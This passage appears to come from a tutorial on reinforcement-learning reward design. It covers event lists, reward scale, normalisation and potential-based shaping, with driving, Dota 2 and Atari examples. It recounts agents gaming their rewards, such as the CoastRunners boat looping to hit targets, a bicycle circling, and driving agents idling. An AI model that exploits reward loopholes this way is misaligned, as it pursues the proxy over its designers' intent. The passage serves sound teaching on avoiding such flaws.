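and the reward is twice the change in this score. Dropping from full health to 90% costs about 0.10, while dropping from 10% to death costs about 0.44, on top of the penalty for dying. The idea is sensible, since the same wound matters more to a hero who is nearly dead. But the team set the curve once, never tuned it, and left it alone for the whole project. It may be a good curve, or its exact shape may hardly matter.

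### Adjusting for opponents, time and teammates

Three adjustments change the value of the entries in the table. The most important one for the choice of events subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes always add up to zero. OpenAI Five learned mostly by playing against itself, and without the subtraction both sides could have earned more by gathering gold in peace than by fighting. Bhatti and colleagues also used the term zero-sum, but for one agent's losses and gains of health, which cancel over time, whereas here the rewards of two opposing teams cancel at every step.

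The subtraction also fills gaps in the table. Nothing in the table rewards defending a tower, and it would be hard to write a rule that detects when a tower would otherwise have fallen. But when a tower falls, each attacker gains 2.25 and each defender loses 2.25, so a team that saves its tower avoids that loss. dfarhi gives this as one reason for the subtraction.

It also makes the table harder to read, because no single entry gives the value of a kill. When a hero dies, its −1 lowers its team's average by 0.2, which gives each of the five opponents +0.2. The killing side gains 1 in total from the death, in addition to the gold, the experience and the −0.6.

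The next adjustment is for time. Heroes become far more powerful during a game, and one that struggles to kill a single creep at the start may later kill many with one stroke. Berner and colleagues found that training would otherwise concentrate on the late game, where most of the reward is. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the start. At 40 minutes the factor is 0.6⁴, or 0.1296. An outermost tower that falls then is worth 2.25 × 0.1296, about 0.29, and a barracks about 0.78, while winning still earns its full 5. A barracks is worth more than the 5 for winning only during the first three and a half minutes, far too early for one to fall.

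In dfarhi's version the factor also applied to the win. The total of 10 for winning would have been worth only about 1.3 at 40 minutes, and the value of a barracks relative to a win would have stayed the same throughout the game. Exempting the win makes winning count for more relative to the other rewards as the game goes on, which the table doesn't show.

The last adjustment, which the team called team spirit, determines how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

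rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0 it keeps everything, and with τ at 1 each hero gets 0.2. With τ at 0.3 the hero that earned the reward gets 0.76 and the others 0.06 each.

Full sharing fits the goal best, because the team wins or loses together. It also makes learning harder at first, because a hero receives reward for things its teammates did. In test runs, no sharing worked best at the beginning, but τ values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. The researchers therefore started τ low and raised it during training.

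### How good the Dota 2 list was

Berner and colleagues say their initial choice of what to reward "worked fairly well", and the agent beat the world champions, so no error in that choice kept it from playing at that level. Each reward's contribution is less clear, because experiments on this scale were expensive and the team left many details of the system only partly tested or untested. In a smaller run with rewards only for winning or losing, the agent still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent, though much more slowly.

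At least one addition to the reward may have been unnecessary. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one of the three lanes that connect the bases, fighting anyone who came. This earned more reward in the short term, but the team lost the resources in the other lanes. The designers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random during training and subtracting 0.15 from the reward for each second a hero spent in the wrong one. Under the values in the table, a hero lost slightly more reward for seven seconds in the wrong lane than for dying. A later comparison of training with and without the assignments found little benefit.

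Creep blocking is a similar case. Skilled players walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, and OpenAI had explicitly rewarded this in an earlier one-on-one version. Later, a team member left a two-on-two agent training over a holiday and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without a reward for it.

One version also had a bug that gave it a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which players normally want to do, yet it still defeated amateur teams. OpenAI concluded that it is possible to beat good human players "while still hiding serious bugs", so strong play is poor evidence that a reward list is correct.

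Berner and colleagues also found a sign that the list was incomplete. While investigating another problem, a team member discovered that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which the team believes is why training had not produced this improvement. The team does not say how the altered agent's play helped it win without producing more of the events on the list.

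### The boat race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the list of rewarded events left out the goal altogether. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course, though most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how their team included the game in a set of racing games for testing learning algorithms. The team used the points as the reward, assuming that they would reflect how well the agent raced.

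The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was 20% higher than human players' and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

Smaller rewards for the targets would not have helped, because the targets were the only source of reward the post describes, and dividing every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The designers needed to reward finishing or making progress, and probably to stop the same targets from giving reward again on every lap. If the targets kept giving reward, a fixed bonus for finishing would have had to exceed the reward from all the laps the boat could make instead.

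Later accounts sometimes describe the case slightly differently. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In the original, they were the game's own scoring system, and nobody had added them to help an agent learn. The game's designers could perhaps count on human players wanting to finish the race anyway, so a ready-made score needs the same checks as a hand-written list.

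OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn by imitating people, who nearly all try to finish the race, or that a person could evaluate some of its episodes. Another option was to infer what matters from many similar games. But OpenAI warned in the same post that an agent trained on racing games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might wrongly treat it as harmless where the stakes are higher.

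### Questions to ask of an event list

A designer can catch many of these errors before training by asking whether each event is a desired outcome or only a means to one, whether the agent can make it happen repeatedly, and whether another entry already rewards it. It also helps to add up what each side receives for each way an episode can end.

Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, use a game of capture the flag with a list short enough to check like this. An attacker tries to take the flag from a defender's base and carry it home without getting tagged. The game's points, multiplied by a constant, serve as the basic reward:

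| Event | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker grabs the flag | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker brings the flag home | +2 | −2 |
| Defender tags the attacker before a grab, or attacker leaves the field | −1 | +2 |
| Defender tags the attacker after a grab | −2 | +1 |

Grabbing the flag is a means to an end, and the attacker can do it again in every round. The list handles this well. An attacker who grabs the flag and then gets tagged ends with 1 − 2 = −1, the same as one who gets tagged without the flag, so the grab earns nothing extra. The defender has no reason to allow a grab, because a tag before the grab earns 2, while a tag after it only makes up for the point lost to the grab.

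The rewards handle leaving the field less well. The attacker loses 1 for leaving, whether or not it has the flag. An attacker who is about to be tagged while carrying the flag can therefore leave the field and end with 0 rather than −1. The defender also gains, ending with +1 rather than 0. Subtracting the opponent's reward, as in Dota 2, would remove this shared gain, because the attacker would end with −1 and the defender with +1 whether the attacker was tagged or left the field.

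## Setting the sizes of the rewards

After choosing the events, a designer has to give each one a number. Only the ratios between these numbers determine which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c also multiplies every return by c:

cr₀ + γcr₁ + γ²cr₂ + … = cG

If every reward is multiplied by 1,000, a policy with a return of 6 still beats one with a return of 4, since their returns become 6,000 and 4,000. The designer can therefore set one reward freely, say 1 for a kill, and then set the others relative to it. The overall scale still matters because neural networks learn badly from very large or very small numbers.

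### Ammunition or a kill

Suppose an agent in a shooting game is standing where ammunition appears now and every 10 steps after that. Each pickup is worth r. The agent can also leave to hunt an enemy, which takes 50 steps, gives 1 for the kill and ends the episode. If it stays forever, its return is

r(1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + …) = r / (1 − γ¹⁰)

If it leaves at once, its return is γ⁵⁰. Staying is therefore better when

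r > γ⁵⁰(1 − γ¹⁰)

With γ at 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.605 × 0.0956, or about 0.058. A pickup worth 0.06, about a seventeenth of a kill, is enough to keep the agent at the ammunition permanently. Collecting for a while and then leaving doesn't beat both options, because its return is a weighted average of theirs.

With γ at 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.0095. The longer horizon raises the kill's value at the start from 0.605 to 0.951, but it raises the value of the endless pickups much more, from about 10r to 100r. A much shorter horizon doesn't help either, because the kill then hardly counts, and at 0.9 the threshold is only 0.0034. The threshold peaks at about 0.067, when γ is near 0.982. So if a pickup is worth more than about a fifteenth of a kill, say a tenth, staying is the better policy whatever the discount factor.

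The damage depends on whether the ammunition runs out. If it appeared only five times, the threshold would be the same, but an agent above it would collect all five and then go for the kill, wasting 50 steps instead of the whole game.

Unlike multiplying every reward by a positive constant, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior has the highest return, because longer episodes collect the extra amount more often. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step adds 1 to the return for staying but about 0.4 to the return for the kill. The two options then have equal returns even if the pickups are worth nothing.

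### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 used shaping, such as rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or turning the steering wheel. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

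Of the ten papers studied in detail, eight used shaping. None of the eight stated which rewards were shaping and which measured the real goal, or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy.

Knox and colleagues tested the sizes of the rewards by comparing two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, so that trip should have the higher return. They compared the trips under nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appeared impossible in the remaining task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. The table shows the estimated returns, starting with the two reward functions that passed. The penalty column leaves out related penalties, such as those for leaving the lane.

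| Task | Penalty for the collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City, reward for distance | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City, reward for speed | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City, reward for matching a target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
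| City, with a separate motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(The appendix gives −515.71 for the crash among pedestrians, which doesn't fit the paper's own formula. The final result for that reward function does match −2,342.)

Most of the penalties are tiny compared with what the car earns by driving. In the city task with a reward for speed, a car going at 60 km/h earns 60 every tenth of a second. As in the Hungry Thirsty study, rewards accumulate, so a penalty of 100 cancels less than a fifth of a second of driving. In the task with a reward for distance, the penalty for completely wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

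The racing game arguably shouldn't count, since nobody gets hurt in it, which leaves six failures out of eight. Knox and colleagues also had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several tasks, though most of the gaps are too wide for this to matter. They calculated the returns without discounting, whereas nearly all of the papers discounted rewards in training. Discounting probably wouldn't fix these rewards. With γ at 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, the effective horizon is ten seconds, but a crash halfway along a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h happens after thirty seconds, so discounting would make the crash penalty count for even less while the car is still parked.

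A successful trip still has a higher return than a crash in every row, so a car that can drive well has a reason to avoid crashing. The flaw matters when the car is choosing between risking a crash and not driving.

### How many kilometres per crash

Real drivers choose between staying at home and a trip that will probably go well. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which a reward function rates the two equally:

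G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. The right side is the loss from a crash divided by the gain from a success, both measured against staying parked. For the intersection, a crash loses 9.1 and a success gains 1.8, so about five successful trips make up for one crash.

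To convert this into a distance, Knox and colleagues add half a trip for the one that ended in the crash and multiply by the length of a trip:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The route through the intersection is about 20 metres long, so its reward function favours driving if the car crashes less than once every 0.11 km. For driving among pedestrians, where trips are about 40 metres, the threshold is one crash every 1.02 km. Both reward functions therefore favour driving even for a car that crashes every couple of kilometres.

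For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per crash. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and assumed that being over the legal alcohol limit makes a crash 37 times as likely. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as this estimate. The comparison is rough, because police reports miss minor collisions and a car is more likely to crash in a crowd or at an intersection than on an open road. Neither problem seems likely to explain a factor of 2,000.

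The same equation shows what a stricter standard would require. Suppose a successful 10 km trip is worth 100, parking is worth 0, and the designer will tolerate one crash per million kilometres. That is 100,000 trip lengths per crash, so p / (1 − p) is 99,999.5, and

G(crash) = −100 × 99,999.5 = −9,999,950

If the car has already earned 50 for the first half of the trip, the crash rate the designer was willing to accept requires a crash penalty of exactly 10 million. Few people would choose this number by intuition, especially since people tend to adjust weights too little even when a range changes much less than it does here.

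Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward in money, so that designers can take some of the ratios between rewards from existing estimates. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km ride were worth $20 after costs, a crash that killed one person would cancel the benefit of 580,000 rides, or 5.8 million kilometres. Other things are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

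### Whether large penalties stop the agent from driving

One objection to a penalty of 10 million is that it would teach the agent not to move. An untrained agent crashes on most trips, so staying parked is its best option, but it can't learn to drive better without driving. Even an agent that crashed on only one trip in a thousand would average a reward of about −9,900 per trip.

Knox and colleagues answer this objection by suggesting that the agent could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The designer could also start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves. In the 10 km example, an agent that crashes on half its trips should still drive if a crash returns no worse than −100. For an agent that crashes once in a thousand trips, the limit is −99,900. The small early penalties would be temporary shaping, and the agent would finish training under the full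 penalty. They argue against keeping the penalty small permanently, because a penalty small enough for a beginner is far too small for an expert. Their reply is plausible, but they did not test it and leave that to future work.

Hand-set penalties are still common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that driving rewards typically represent safety with a fixed collision penalty that the designer chooses, though in some versions the penalty grows with the car's speed or the damage. None of these versions penalizes a near miss.

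In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) cite the review by Knox and colleagues but keep the collision penalty small. Their agent drives in CARLA, a city simulator, and earns one point for each percent of the route it completes, so a whole trip is worth 100. Lesser faults such as speeding multiply this reward by a factor below 1. A collision ends the episode and also subtracts 1 point. Jaeger and colleagues explain that this penalty has to be small so that, early in training, it doesn't punish the agent for starting to drive.

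This reward fails the parking test, because a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 and a car that stays parked gets 0. Suppose the car has half the route left and faces a junction where it will crash with probability q. Ignoring discounting, driving on earns a higher expected reward than stopping for good when 50(1 − q) − q is positive, which is true for any q below 98%.

The trained agent was nevertheless much safer than earlier ones. Its rate of collisions with other vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, an earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning. Crashing still forfeits the rest of the route and parking earns nothing, so the agent earns the most points by driving carefully. The benchmark's driving score also gives some credit for a crash halfway and none for parking. The reward is therefore close to valid by the benchmark's measure, but that measure would also fail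 the parking test. An agent like this has learned to drive carefully in a simulator where it has to drive, but it hasn't learned when not to drive.

Jaeger and colleagues also found problems with Roach's reward, which adds up separate rewards for speed, position and direction. It rewards the car for standing still at a red light, and some agents learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. As in the ammunition problem, the agent can keep collecting a small reward indefinitely. In Jaeger and colleagues' own design, the agent can't earn more than 100 points however long it waits.

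The results also depended heavily on the size of the batches of experience that the algorithm learns from. This training setting has nothing to do with driving, yet it changed which of the two rewards did better. With small batches, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34 and the simpler one to 21. With batches four times as large, the scores were 2 and 38. Under Roach's reward, the agent was stuck standing still on many routes, which already earned it good marks for position and direction.

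When the true task measure is a weighted sum, the designer can use the same ratios in the reward. A second benchmark, nuPlan, weights progress, time to collision, speed and comfort 5:5:4:2 in its score. Jaeger and colleagues put these weights into the reward and doubled the training data, and the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in traffic that did not react to the car. They don't recommend this reward in general, because in preliminary CARLA experiments the agent again got stuck not driving. In nuPlan the car is already moving at the start, so this is less of a problem.

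### Overall scale and neural networks

Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the best policy unchanged but can stop an agent from finding it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested this on Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a ball. A standard algorithm called A2C scored about 0.99 out of 1 with the normal rewards and 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times as large. It also scored close to zero with rewards 1,000 times smaller.

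van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain why this can happen. Many algorithms train a neural network to predict returns, and correct its weights according to how far each prediction was off. If all rewards double, the errors double as well. The weights in the network's last layer also have to double, so that it can make predictions twice as large. The corrections to the earlier layers depend on the product of these two quantities, so they quadruple. Corrections that are too large can wreck what the network has learned, and ones that are too small teach it almost nothing.

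This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the same settings on many games. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the typical size of the corrections varied by a factor of more than a million across 57 Atari games. No single step size, the setting that controls how strongly the network reacts to an error, could suit all the games.

How much scale matters also depends on the algorithm. Adam, a widely used method for updating networks, adjusts each correction according to the size of recent ones. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam seemed to cancel out much of the difference in scale in an agent with a single set of predictions. Luo also tested Disco103, a learning algorithm found by computer search, which scored at least 0.8 on Catch with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size.

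### What clipping discards

DQN, the algorithm that made deep reinforcement learning famous in 2015 by playing Atari games, handled reward scale by clipping every reward above 1 to 1 and every reward below −1 to −1. This limits the size of the errors but, unlike multiplying every reward by the same number, changes the ratios between rewards.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet gives 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. Clipping makes both worth 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting agent as maximising how often good things happen instead of their total value. Dividing every reward by 1,600 would have kept a 1,600-point ghost worth 64 times as much as a pellet.

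Clipping can do the same to a hand-written reward. In Jueng's grid game, it would turn the +10 for the goal and the −10 for a pit into +1 and −1, but leave the −0.1 per step alone. The step penalty would become ten times as large relative to the other two rewards. Reaching the goal would still be best, with a return of about 0.1, but an agent that hasn't found the goal yet would now do better to walk straight into the nearest pit than to wander forever. With the original numbers, wandering forever returns −2 and the pit returns −8.9. After clipping, wandering still returns −2, but the pit returns only −1.1.

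### Adaptive normalisation

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which keeps the original rewards and rescales what the network has to predict. It keeps a running average μ and standard deviation σ of the target returns, and trains the network to predict

(target − μ) / σ

which usually stays within a convenient range. The agent converts the prediction back by multiplying by σ and adding μ. Every reward goes through the same conversion, so the ratios survive.

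μ and σ change as the agent improves, which would alter every prediction the network makes if Pop-Art didn't adjust the last layer at the same time. For example, if σ rises from 1 to 10 and μ stays at 0, Pop-Art divides the last layer's weights by 10. A prediction of 5 becomes 0.5, which still converts to 5.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested the importance of this step by training a network to output numbers up to 1,023, with a target of 65,535 once in every thousand examples. Without any normalisation, the network needed such a small step size to survive the rare number that it learned slowly. With normalisation but no adjustment of the last layer, it learned faster but made large errors on ordinary numbers after each rare one. Pop-Art largely avoided both problems.

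On Atari games, Pop-Art reduced the variation in the size of the corrections from a factor of more than a million to less than a hundred. The agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, and its performance in Frostbite rose from less than half the human level to nearly human level. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, but the median gain was only 0.4%, and it did much worse on some games.

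In Time Pilot, for instance, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent trained with clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor of 0.99 partly caused this, because it made both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping may have hidden this problem by making large immediate rewards count for less.

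Later Atari agents handled reward scale in other ways. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all the games and found that, without clipping or Pop-Art, it learned nothing on at least half of them. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a squashing function had by then become the dominant method for unclipped rewards. The network learns a compressed version of each value, roughly its square root, and the agent reverses the compression when it needs the original value. Disco103 also uses a function of this kind.

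*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still lists clipping rewards to [−1, 1] among standard implementation details. Many agents instead normalise the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes subtracting the batch average from the advantages and dividing by their standard deviation as a common trick that often helps, but notes that both statistics are unreliable when the batch is small. Jaeger and colleagues normalise advantages in this way. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives a short proof for a similar step, normalising the returns. With this step, multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not affect standard policy-gradient training.

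Normalisation doesn't always fix problems of scale. In Luo's test, Pop-Art raised A2C's score on Catch from 0.002 to 0.996 when the rewards were 1,000 times too large, but didn't help when they were 1,000 times too small. It also can't correct a bad ratio between rewards, so if a pickup is worth 0.06 of a kill, the best policy is still to stay with the ammunition.

### Normalising several rewards together

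Training for language models often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows what this does when there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer gets a total of 0 and the other gets 1, the normalised values are −0.71 and 0.71. The values are the same if the better answer gets 2, even though it then satisfies both criteria instead of one. The difference disappears because GRPO divides by a different number for each question. Dividing every reward by the same number would preserve it.

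A reward with a wide range can also outweigh the others. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that large-scale rewards can dominate the shared standard deviation, and proposes using the correlations between rewards to remove this effect of scale. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately before adding them up. They trained a small model to call software tools, with a reward of −3 to 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. Separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. But it also gives every reward the same spread, which removes the sizes the designer originally chose, so the designer has to express priorities through weights applied afterwards.

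Small changes to the normalisation can have large effects. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a model to write reusable solvers, then changed only the formula for one maximum used to normalise the reward. The average pass rate fell from 97.8% to 70.4%. Three runs with the new formula reached 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so a designer who had tried only the third would have missed the problem.

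Changing a reward's weight doesn't always have the effect a designer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and w for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Lowering w from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when w was 0.25. They attribute this to short answers being easier to learn than correct ones, as the model learns to keep its answers short long before it learns to solve the problems.

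The ratios alone could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a short answer to a hard problem has a 10% chance of being correct and a long one 40%. The short answer earns 0.1 + w on average and the long one 0.4, so the long answer earns more only if w is below 0.3. The model should therefore write the short answer whether the weight is 0.75 or 0.5.

Liu and colleagues had more success giving the length reward only to correct answers. In the same example, the short answer then earns 0.1 × (1 + w), which is at most 0.2 for the weights they tried, so the long answer always earns more. With w at 1 and separate normalisation, this change raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

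## Placing the rewards in time

How much a reward of 1 adds to the return depends on how often the agent can collect it and how long it has to wait. A designer can choose sensible events to reward and sensible reward sizes, and still get the wrong behaviour because of the timing.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that the agent learned to balance with only a penalty for falling over. The longest of its first 151 rides was 7 metres. After about 500 falls on average, it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

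When the agent was first trained to ride to the goal, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward for heading towards the goal and received no penalty for heading away from it. Klassen (2016) quotes the original account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Suppose each metre closer to the goal earned 1 point and the goal was 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there would earn 1,000 points. A lap with a radius of 35 metres would earn about 70 points on the half that approaches the goal and nothing on the other half, so fifteen laps would earn more than riding straight to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle, which probably made this behaviour easy to find.

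Some retellings change the details. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list posted on an online forum, describes the agent riding in "tiny circles", but the circles were 40 to 100 metres across. The same list includes a soccer robot that got a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate so that it touched the ball as often as possible.

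Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. The direct route from the far end therefore totals 97. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move between positions, the direct route totals 106. But moving forward now earns 2 and moving back still loses 1, so each trip back and forth gains 1. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total by making another such trip before entering the goal.

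Discounting can hide this error. With γ at 0.99, going back and forth forever returns about 51 and the direct route about 103, so the agent should still head for the goal. With γ at 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106, so the agent should go back and forth instead.

### Rewards for progress that cancel out

The agent would have no reason to circle if moving away cost as much as moving closer earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s) called its potential. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

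F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and also gives the goal a potential of 9. Without discounting, a forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A trip back and forth therefore loses 2, as it did before shaping.

To see why this works for any route, add up the shaping rewards over T steps:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

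When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. Without discounting, a loop starts and ends in the same state and earns zero shaping reward. With discounting, a loop's shaping rewards may add up to a small nonzero amount, but the rest of the episode cancels it. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the last term. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

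Subtracting the same number from every policy's return doesn't change how the policies rank, so the best policy stays the best. A policy whose return is within 1 of the best under the shaped reward is also within 1 of the best under the original.

The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and, if there is no discounting, that every policy eventually reaches an end state. According to Knox, people often overlook these conditions, and the simplest version of the theory, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, does not cover neural networks.

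Progress rewards need particular care at end states. A car that earns one point for each percent of its route and crashes halfway keeps 50 points under an ordinary progress reward. If progress is instead a potential that drops to zero in the crash, the last step subtracts those 50 points. Crashing then scores less than staying parked, even with a collision penalty of only 1. The same rule subtracts all 100 points at the destination, so the designer needs a separate reward for arriving. How much risk the car should take then depends on the arrival reward and the collision penalty, as it would without shaping.

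Leaving γ out of the formula is another easy mistake. With γ at 0.99, gaining 3 and losing 3 one step later nets 0.03, because the later loss is discounted. Omitting γ in effect adds an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. In a state with a potential of 100, the agent receives an extra 1 per step for as long as it stays there.

A larger version of this error is to reward the agent for the current value of the potential, Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which covers a robot locomotion task, contrasts this with rewarding improvement in Φ. If Φ measures how closely a robot follows a commanded speed, the direct version rewards the robot at every step for holding that speed, while the potential-based version mainly rewards it for reaching it. If the designer wants the robot to hold the speed, the reward for holding it belongs in the original reward function and is not a shaping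 reward.

Without discounting, Bhatti and colleagues' Doom reward for changes in health has the potential form, with Φ equal to health divided by 100. It departs from the rule only when a match ends with the agent alive, because the potential is then not zero and the agent earns extra reward for finishing healthy. Wu and Tian's ammunition rewards can't come from any potential, because an agent that uses one unit and picks up another has the same amount of ammunition as before but has gained 0.11 in reward.

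Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of shaping may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Other shaping can still be harmless in a particular game. For example, a bonus the agent can collect only once may be too small to change the best policy.

### What a potential does not fix

Shaping rewards with a potential Φ doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms, this kind of shaping leads to the same updates as starting the agent with estimates of future reward based on Φ. A good potential therefore helps the agent learn faster, but a bad one gives it wrong estimates that it has to correct.

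Suppose the potential makes a dead end look 10 points better than it is. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the agent needs 22 updates to bring its estimate within 1 point of the true value, even if every update uses the correct target. In a large game with many such states, correcting these errors could take more time than the shaping saves.

The ideal potential is the return the agent could get from each state under the best policy. The agent would then only have to look one step ahead, but a designer who knew those returns would hardly need to train it. Ng and colleagues approximated them in a grid where every step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random direction. Since the agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per attempt, they set

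Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

A square eight moves from the goal thus gets −10. They also tested half this potential.

In another version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole task. This is close to what designers want from a rule such as "pick up the key", because the agent gets credit for each subgoal but can't get it again by going back.

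Hu and colleagues point out that potentials involve the same guesswork as hand-written rewards. Later variants let the potential depend on the agent's action or change over time, which gives the designer more ways to express advice but doesn't make the advice correct. If the original reward favours the wrong policy, it will still be favoured after potential-based shaping.

### Rewards per step and early endings

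Designers often add a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry, or a small reward per step to keep it going. In a task that never ends, neither changes the best policy. A constant c adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

to every return, so a constant of 1 adds 100 to all of them when γ is 0.99. Knox gives the general condition: a constant is harmless if, from each state, every possible course of events lasts equally long. Most games fail this condition because the agent can win or die at different times.

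Suppose every step costs 1, dying costs another 10 and reaching the goal earns 5. The goal is 20 steps away, and the agent can also die on its first step. Without discounting,

dying at once = −1 − 10 = −11

reaching the goal = −20 + 5 = −15

The best policy is to die immediately. Someone reading only the numbers could easily miss this, because the reward for the goal is positive and dying has the largest penalty on the list.

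The same numbers would work if the goal were fewer than 16 steps away. With the goal at 20 steps, the designer could reduce the step penalty to below 0.79, raise the goal reward above 9 or raise the death penalty above 14. These limits depend on the distance. With the goal at 40 steps, the death penalty would have to exceed 34. A more reliable solution is to give an agent that dies the step penalties for all the steps left before the time limit, so that it can't avoid them by ending the episode early.

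Discounting changes the result again:

| Discount factor | Die at once | Reach the goal | Wander forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 1) | −11 | −15 | No limit to the loss |
| 0.99 | −11 | −14.1 | −100 |
| 0.9 | −11 | −8.1 | −10 |

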